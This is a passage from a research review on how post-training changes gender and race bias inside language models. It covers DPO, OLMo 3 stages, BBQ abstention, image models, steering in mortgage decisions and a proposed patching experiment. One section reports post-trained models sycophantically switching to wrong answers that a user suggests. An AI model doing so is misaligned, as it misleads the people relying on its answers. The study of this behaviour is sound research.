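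They suggest that the training doesn't carry over to the more complex task. Their examples point to a more specific reason, which is again the author's own reading. The model may have learned to avoid gender wherever the text allows it, which would explain the difference between the tasks. Before fine-tuning, a reading text about a librarian begins "Meet Emily, a librarian." Afterwards, it describes what a librarian does and calls librarians "they". Gender is harder to avoid in a bedtime story, because it usually needs a main character. The nurse in the story is called Luna before fine-tuning and Emma after it, and both are women.

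Counting only the completions that mention a gender would test whether fine-tuning just taught the model to avoid mentioning it. If women make up the same share of the secretaries in those completions before and after fine-tuning, the model learned avoidance. If the share moves towards one half, the association between secretaries and women has less influence on the model's output.

LoRA would make it easy to find where the change happened. Its corrections are separate from the original weights, so a researcher could switch them off in one layer at a time, restoring that layer's original weights, and see when the bias returns. Bouchouchi and colleagues measured the residual stream rather than individual heads or MLP layers, so their results show that encoded gender survives, but not which components carry it or reduce its influence.

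### Preference training against toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined a comparable change in more detail, for toxic language rather than gender bias. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely than the other. The toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training, where 1 means an identical direction. The MLP neurons (here, hidden units) that promote toxic words still promoted the same words, but they were less active because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted their input. Lee and colleagues conclude that the training bypassed the capabilities learned in pretraining rather than removing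 them.

This matches the case where w stays at 2 and r falls to 0.1. Transplanting activity would suggest that the toxic neurons had changed, and only comparing the weights shows that they had not. So even very similar weights are poor evidence that a model behaves as before.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this explanation incomplete. They took each model before preference training, set its toxic neurons to their average activity after that training, and left all other neurons unchanged. Changing 256 toxic neurons this way reproduced 24% of the fall in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it. If training against gender bias works the same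 way, a researcher who measures only the heads and neurons found in an earlier search for bias will miss most of what the training did.

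## Base and post-trained versions of the same model compared

The training described in the last section targeted gender bias or toxicity directly. General post-training has broader aims, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, but many people assume it also reduces social bias. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested this assumption on OLMo 3, a successor of the OLMo model that Veloso and Schütze studied. OLMo 3's developer publishes the training data and the model after every stage of training.

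### More women after post-training in OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model:

- Base is the model after pretraining.
- SFT adds supervised fine-tuning on example answers.
- DPO adds direct preference optimisation.
- RLVR adds reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Each version wrote short life stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the occupation and education but not the gender, and invited the model to fill in details such as the name. A separate language model labelled the main character of each of the 9,600 stories as male, female or neither. On stories where the prompt stated a gender, its labels matched the stated gender 90.5% of the time.

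The odds of a female character are the number of women divided by the number of men. The table shows how much these odds grew compared with the base model. *The last two columns are the author's own calculation.*

| Version | Odds compared with base (95% interval) | If base writes 10% women | If base writes 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 20% | 70% |
| DPO | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 24% | 73% |
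| RLVR | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 26% | 76% |

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that every stage raises the odds further. The evidence for the later stages is weak, because the three intervals overlap widely and the odds grow by a factor of only 1.36 from SFT to RLVR. The larger jump from base to SFT may come partly from a change of prompt. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a text that breaks off after "The nurse is", whereas they asked the other versions to write a story.

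The occupation still matters far more than the training stage. The odds of a woman are 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. In log-odds, secretaries and carpenters are 7.2 apart, and all of post-training adds 1.1 *(the author's calculation)*. Gadhia and colleagues therefore say that the base model's stereotypes persist. Their regression can't show whether the gap between secretaries and carpenters narrowed, because it fits one effect per occupation for all four versions. The evidence that the stereotypes persist comes from the separate rates for each occupation, in which the male-dominated jobs remain the least likely to get a woman.

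OLMo 3 therefore seems to have gained a general preference for female characters on top of its stereotypes. Yu and Ananiadou measured a general preference in the opposite direction in the original Llama. The base version of OLMo 3 already writes more women than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, and post-training widens this gap. They use the statistics as a reference point and do not think a model should match them.

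There is no obvious explanation in the fine-tuning data. In about 2.1 million samples, female words such as "she" and "mother" occur 7.7% more often than male ones, which the researchers judge too small a surplus to explain odds that more than double. Most mentions of the 15 occupations in the data refer to men. But the researchers labelled occupations only in the user's half of each sample, while fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the other half. This leaves one likely cause unexamined, because a few thousand example stories about women could teach the model whom to write about while hardly changing the total word count. Counting the male and female characters invented in the example answers would test this.

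Post-training also changed the stories whose prompts stated a gender. The base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. After each post-training stage, the stories about women varied less than those about men, by about half a standard deviation, because variety grew much more for men *(the author's calculation from the published coefficients)*. A model can thus write about more women while varying its stories about them less than its stories about men.

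### Abstaining instead of choosing

A model asked about two people can often answer "unknown", which it can't do when a story needs a main character. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models, including 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions from the Llama and Gemma families. It concludes that instruction tuning mainly makes models abstain and leaves their internal representations largely unchanged.

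The evidence for abstention comes from BBQ, the multiple-choice questions that Martra and colleagues also used. On ambiguous questions the fair answer is "unknown". In two of the Gemma pairs, more than half of the questions on which the base model had picked a person became "unknown" after tuning. The bias score for these questions is

score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotypical answers / answers that pick a person − 1)

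Accuracy here is the share of "unknown" answers, so abstaining lowers the score even if the remaining answers lean as strongly towards the stereotype as before. An invented example with 100 questions shows the effect:

| Version | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Unknown | Lean of the answers that pick a person | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tuned, abstains evenly | 12 | 8 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
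| Tuned, abstains unevenly | 50 | 10 | 40 | 67 | 40 |

Abstention that removes stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers in equal proportion cuts the score by four fifths but doesn't change how far the remaining answers lean toward the stereotype. Uneven abstention can make the score worse. Jeong and colleagues found this in Llama 3.2 3B, where tuning mostly removed answers that went against the stereotype, and the average score over all types of bias rose from 12.0 to 15.7.

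Abstention doesn't fully explain the drop in bias scores after post-training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score fell from 18.6 to 1.4 on ambiguous questions and from 31.4 to 4.8 on questions with a clear answer. The score for clear questions leaves out "unknown" answers, so abstaining equally from stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers couldn't have lowered it. The tuned model may also be better at following the text, and so rely less on stereotypes.

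UnQover, another set of questions, offers two people and no "unknown" option. Tuned models that had mostly abstained on BBQ showed stereotypical preferences again on UnQover, especially the small ones. GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version, often abstained on BBQ and leaned towards women on UnQover, the same direction as OLMo 3. Some heavily tuned models refused to choose even without an "unknown" option.

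The claim about internal representations is based on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how well two models agree on which prompts resemble one another. For five pairs of base and tuned models, the average score between matching layers was at least 0.94, and late layers changed more than early ones.

A high CKA score is weak evidence that post-training preserved a layer's gender signal. If the layer's activity varied along 100 equally strong directions, one of which encoded gender, and post-training deleted only that direction, CKA would fall only from 1 to 0.995 *(the author's own illustration)*. Only a measure aimed at gender can show what happened to the gender signal.

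### A female signal that fades in late layers

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* applies such a measure to both versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The test images show people at work with their faces hidden or their backs to the viewer. When asked what the person was doing, the tuned version almost never mentioned a gender. When asked to guess the person's gender, it called 85% of the florists and 88% of the hairdressers male, but 67% of the nurses female. The neutral answers disappear when the model has to choose, as they do with BBQ and UnQover.

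To see what the model encodes at each layer, the researchers compute a score in four steps:

1. Take the activity at one patch of the image and translate it into the space of the model's word vectors.
2. Find the 20 nearest words in a list of male and female words such as "father" and "mother".
3. Subtract the number of male words from the number of female ones and divide by 20. With 14 female and 6 male words, the patch scores 0.4.
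4. Average the scores of the 5% of patches with the strongest lean in either direction.

In both versions, images of nurses and florists score as female in the middle layers, peaking around layer 16, and the score then falls towards the output. Images of firefighters and construction workers score as male and remain so or become more strongly male. The female score falls less in the base model. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates the asymmetry and instruction tuning strengthens it. They compare only one pair of models, with 25 images per occupation, and give no statistical test of the difference between the two versions.

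The layer score, like a probe's result, is only correlational, since later layers might not use what it measures. The researchers therefore intervened in the tuned version. When they removed a gender direction, computed from the word vectors, from all image patches at layer 16, the number of nurses the model called female fell from 13 of 20 images (65%) to 6 (30%). In another test, adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of female answers for three occupations from 22% to 100%, while a random direction of the same length had almost no effect. So the signal in the middle layers influences the answer. But the researchers did not intervene in the base model or identify which heads or MLP layers weaken the signal later on, so there is no causal evidence that instruction tuning strengthened a mechanism that suppresses it.

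The curves could also be explained more simply than by a filter that acts only on female signals *(the author's own reading)*. If the late layers moved every image towards "male" by the same amount, female scores would fall and male scores would grow, as they do in Qwen2-VL. Images without people could separate the two explanations, because a uniform shift would give them a male score in the late layers too. The researchers report an average close to zero for ten such images but don't break it down by layer.

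The fading seems to be specific to images. When the researchers gave the tuned model only the word "nurse", "librarian" or "florist", the female signal grew stronger towards the output. The comparison therefore can't show how post-training changes the model's processing of a sentence such as "The nurse said that".

### Equal mortgage decisions with a race signal inside

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, intervened at many layers of a text model, but studied race rather than gender. They gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 48 layers, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, with one name associated with Black Americans and the other with White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with White-associated names, and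 its decision differed in only 22 pairs.

For each layer, they computed the average difference in activity between the versions of an application with Black-associated and White-associated names, at the last position, where the model outputs its decision. The length of this difference vector grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They then added multiples of the vector to the activity of 32 approved applications with White-associated names, shifting it toward that of the Black-associated versions. In layers 18 to 24, the largest multiple turned almost all the approvals into denials, while in early and late layers it changed few decisions. Shifting denied applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction rarely led to an approval.

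Tripathy and Buckmann infer that the layers after 24 stop the race signal from affecting the decision, and that the last layer removes most of the signal as a "fail-safe". The drop in the last layer may instead come from rescaling. The researchers ran the model with the Hugging Face library, which usually returns the last layer's vector after the model's final rescaling step, and rescaling would shrink any difference between two vectors *(the author's own reading)*.

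The interventions are also much stronger than the patches in a mediation analysis. The average difference is about 1% as large as the activity, and the experimenters added up to 40 times that difference, or about 40% of the activity's size. Measuring a natural indirect effect would mean using the difference at its normal size. The result shows that a large intervention along this direction can change a decision, but not that the race signal affects decisions in ordinary use.

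The length of the vectors matters for two other results. When Tripathy and Buckmann inserted vectors from late layers into layer 24, the vectors changed decisions at smaller multiples. They take this as proof that the late signal remains relevant to the decision, but the late vectors are much longer, and the published formula doesn't scale them to a common length. The control has the same weakness, because it used differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions but are also much shorter. A random vector of equal length, like the one in the image study, would be a better comparison.

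The pattern also differs between models. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, pushing was most effective on approved applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of the result in Gemma, and it worked in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the interventions did not reliably change decisions, because the model often stopped giving either of the two permitted answers.

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for instructions that would bring out unequal treatment. The most effective one told Gemma to consider the applicant's "overall presentation", including the name, and approvals fell to 10.0% for Black-associated names and 37.6% for White-associated ones. Training only 5,888 parameters to deny the first group also produced unequal treatment. The training result shows that a small change is enough to make the model discriminate, but it is weaker evidence of hidden bias, since any model that can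 tell the names apart could probably learn such a rule.

None of this shows what post-training contributed, and Tripathy and Buckmann write that the causal role of instruction tuning "remains unclear". They tried the pretrained version of Gemma, but it approved every application regardless of credit score. This is a general obstacle to this kind of study, because a base model that can't do the task provides no decisions to compare.

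In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a similar gap between activity and output for attributes including gender. They derived an expertise direction by comparing activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". This direction affects decisions about competence. In a hiring task, adding it raised the share of candidates that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%.

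Fuentes and Mueller then added "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man" to questions about work. They report that gender changes the expertise score in three instruction-tuned models but hardly changes how complex the answers are, and they call this a latent bias. But they note in the figure caption that the differences for gender and race are not significant. Their evidence for a latent gender bias is therefore much weaker than their evidence that the expertise direction matters.

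### Post-training can also create a signal

In the image study, post-training works on a signal that pretraining had already put there. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern for biases unrelated to gender, including sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is (C)", a false earlier reply from the assistant, or examples with wrong answers.

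They counted how often a model that had answered a question correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested:

| Model family | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five base models hardly ever followed the cue. Qwen is the exception, and Gupta and colleagues note that its developers used tuned models to write some of its pretraining data. That might explain the result, but they couldn't test it. The table shows counts, not rates, so a base model that answers fewer questions correctly to begin with has fewer chances to switch.

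For each post-trained model, the researchers averaged the internal activity on prompts where the model switched and subtracted the average on prompts where it didn't. The resulting direction predicted switching on other datasets, with an average AUROC between 0.69 and 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen switched prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen unswitched one, so guessing would give 0.5. Subtracting the direction while the model ran restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the switched cases, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

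Most base models switch too rarely to provide such a contrast. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran the same prompts through the base model and tried to predict from its activity which ones the post-trained model would switch on. Because some questions are harder even without the cue, they repeated the test on versions without it and took the difference. In the four base models other than Qwen, the cue improved the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09, and the base model's direction had almost no similarity to the post-trained one. They conclude that post-training makes the signal three to five times stronger and changes its direction.

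The multiple is less certain than the conclusion. It is based on post-trained models' improvement over a random direction and base models' improvement over the version without the cue, and the test for base models is stricter. For the cue in which the user suggests an answer, the averages over the four families are 0.83 after post-training and 0.70 before it. Measured from 0.5 in both cases, the signal is only about 1.7 times as strong after post-training *(the author's calculation)*. For five other kinds of cue, the averages are 0.73 and 0.54, and the multiple is about six. The base models are also at a disadvantage because they have to predict another model's mistakes.

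Even so, post-training clearly does more than strengthen or weaken existing signals. This makes sense, because a model learns to attend to a user's opinions mostly from training on conversations, whereas ordinary text is full of associations between women and nursing. Gender stereotypes are therefore more likely than attention to users' opinions to carry over from the base model. But OLMo 3's general preference for female characters grew after pretraining and may be partly new.

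### An experiment on OLMo 3

None of these studies measures the indirect effects of heads, MLP layers or neurons on gender bias in both a base model and its preference-tuned version. Gadhia and colleagues measured only behaviour, Jeong and colleagues' internal measure is not about gender, and the image study intervened in only one version. OLMo 3 would suit the missing experiment, because all four versions are public and each one started from the weights of the one before. A possible design has five steps:

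1. Give every version the same plain text to continue, such as "The nurse said that". A base model can do this, so the comparison avoids both the change of prompt in the OLMo 3 study and the failure of the base model in the mortgage study. Repeat the test in chat format with the three tuned versions, since post-training may have more effect there.
2. Use "carpenter" as the replacement for "nurse", and not "man", so that the patch carries a stereotype and no factual gender. Test "sister" and "brother" separately to see whether factual gender changes as well.
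3. Patch each head and each MLP layer in every version, and record the difference between the logits of "she" and "he". Also record the probability of "they", in case the model has learned to avoid gender.
4. Repeat the search within each version using other occupations and sentences, to measure how much the rankings vary by chance.
5. Move the activity of the components whose effects changed from the base model into the tuned versions and back, to tell gating from rewiring.

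The indirect effects alone could miss the main change that Gadhia and colleagues found. Write the logit difference between "she" and "he" for an occupation as b + s, where b is the model's general preference for "she" and s depends on the occupation. Replacing "nurse" with "carpenter" changes the difference by

(b + s_carpenter) − (b + s_nurse) = s_carpenter − s_nurse

The general preference b cancels out. It also cancels out in the 2020 bias ratio, because a change in b multiplies the ratio for both occupations by the same factor. If post-training raised b by 1.1 and left every s unchanged, the total effect and all the indirect effects could stay the same while the model wrote about many more women. Researchers therefore also have to compare the same sentence across versions. Inserting the base model's activity into the tuned model, one component at a time, would show which component adds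 the extra preference for "she".

The final stage of OLMo 3's training, RLVR, could serve as a control. It rewards answers that a program can check, so its data probably contains little about occupations such as nurse or carpenter. If the ranking of components changes as much between DPO and RLVR as between the base model and SFT, the changes are probably a side effect of further training and not a result of the model learning something about gender.
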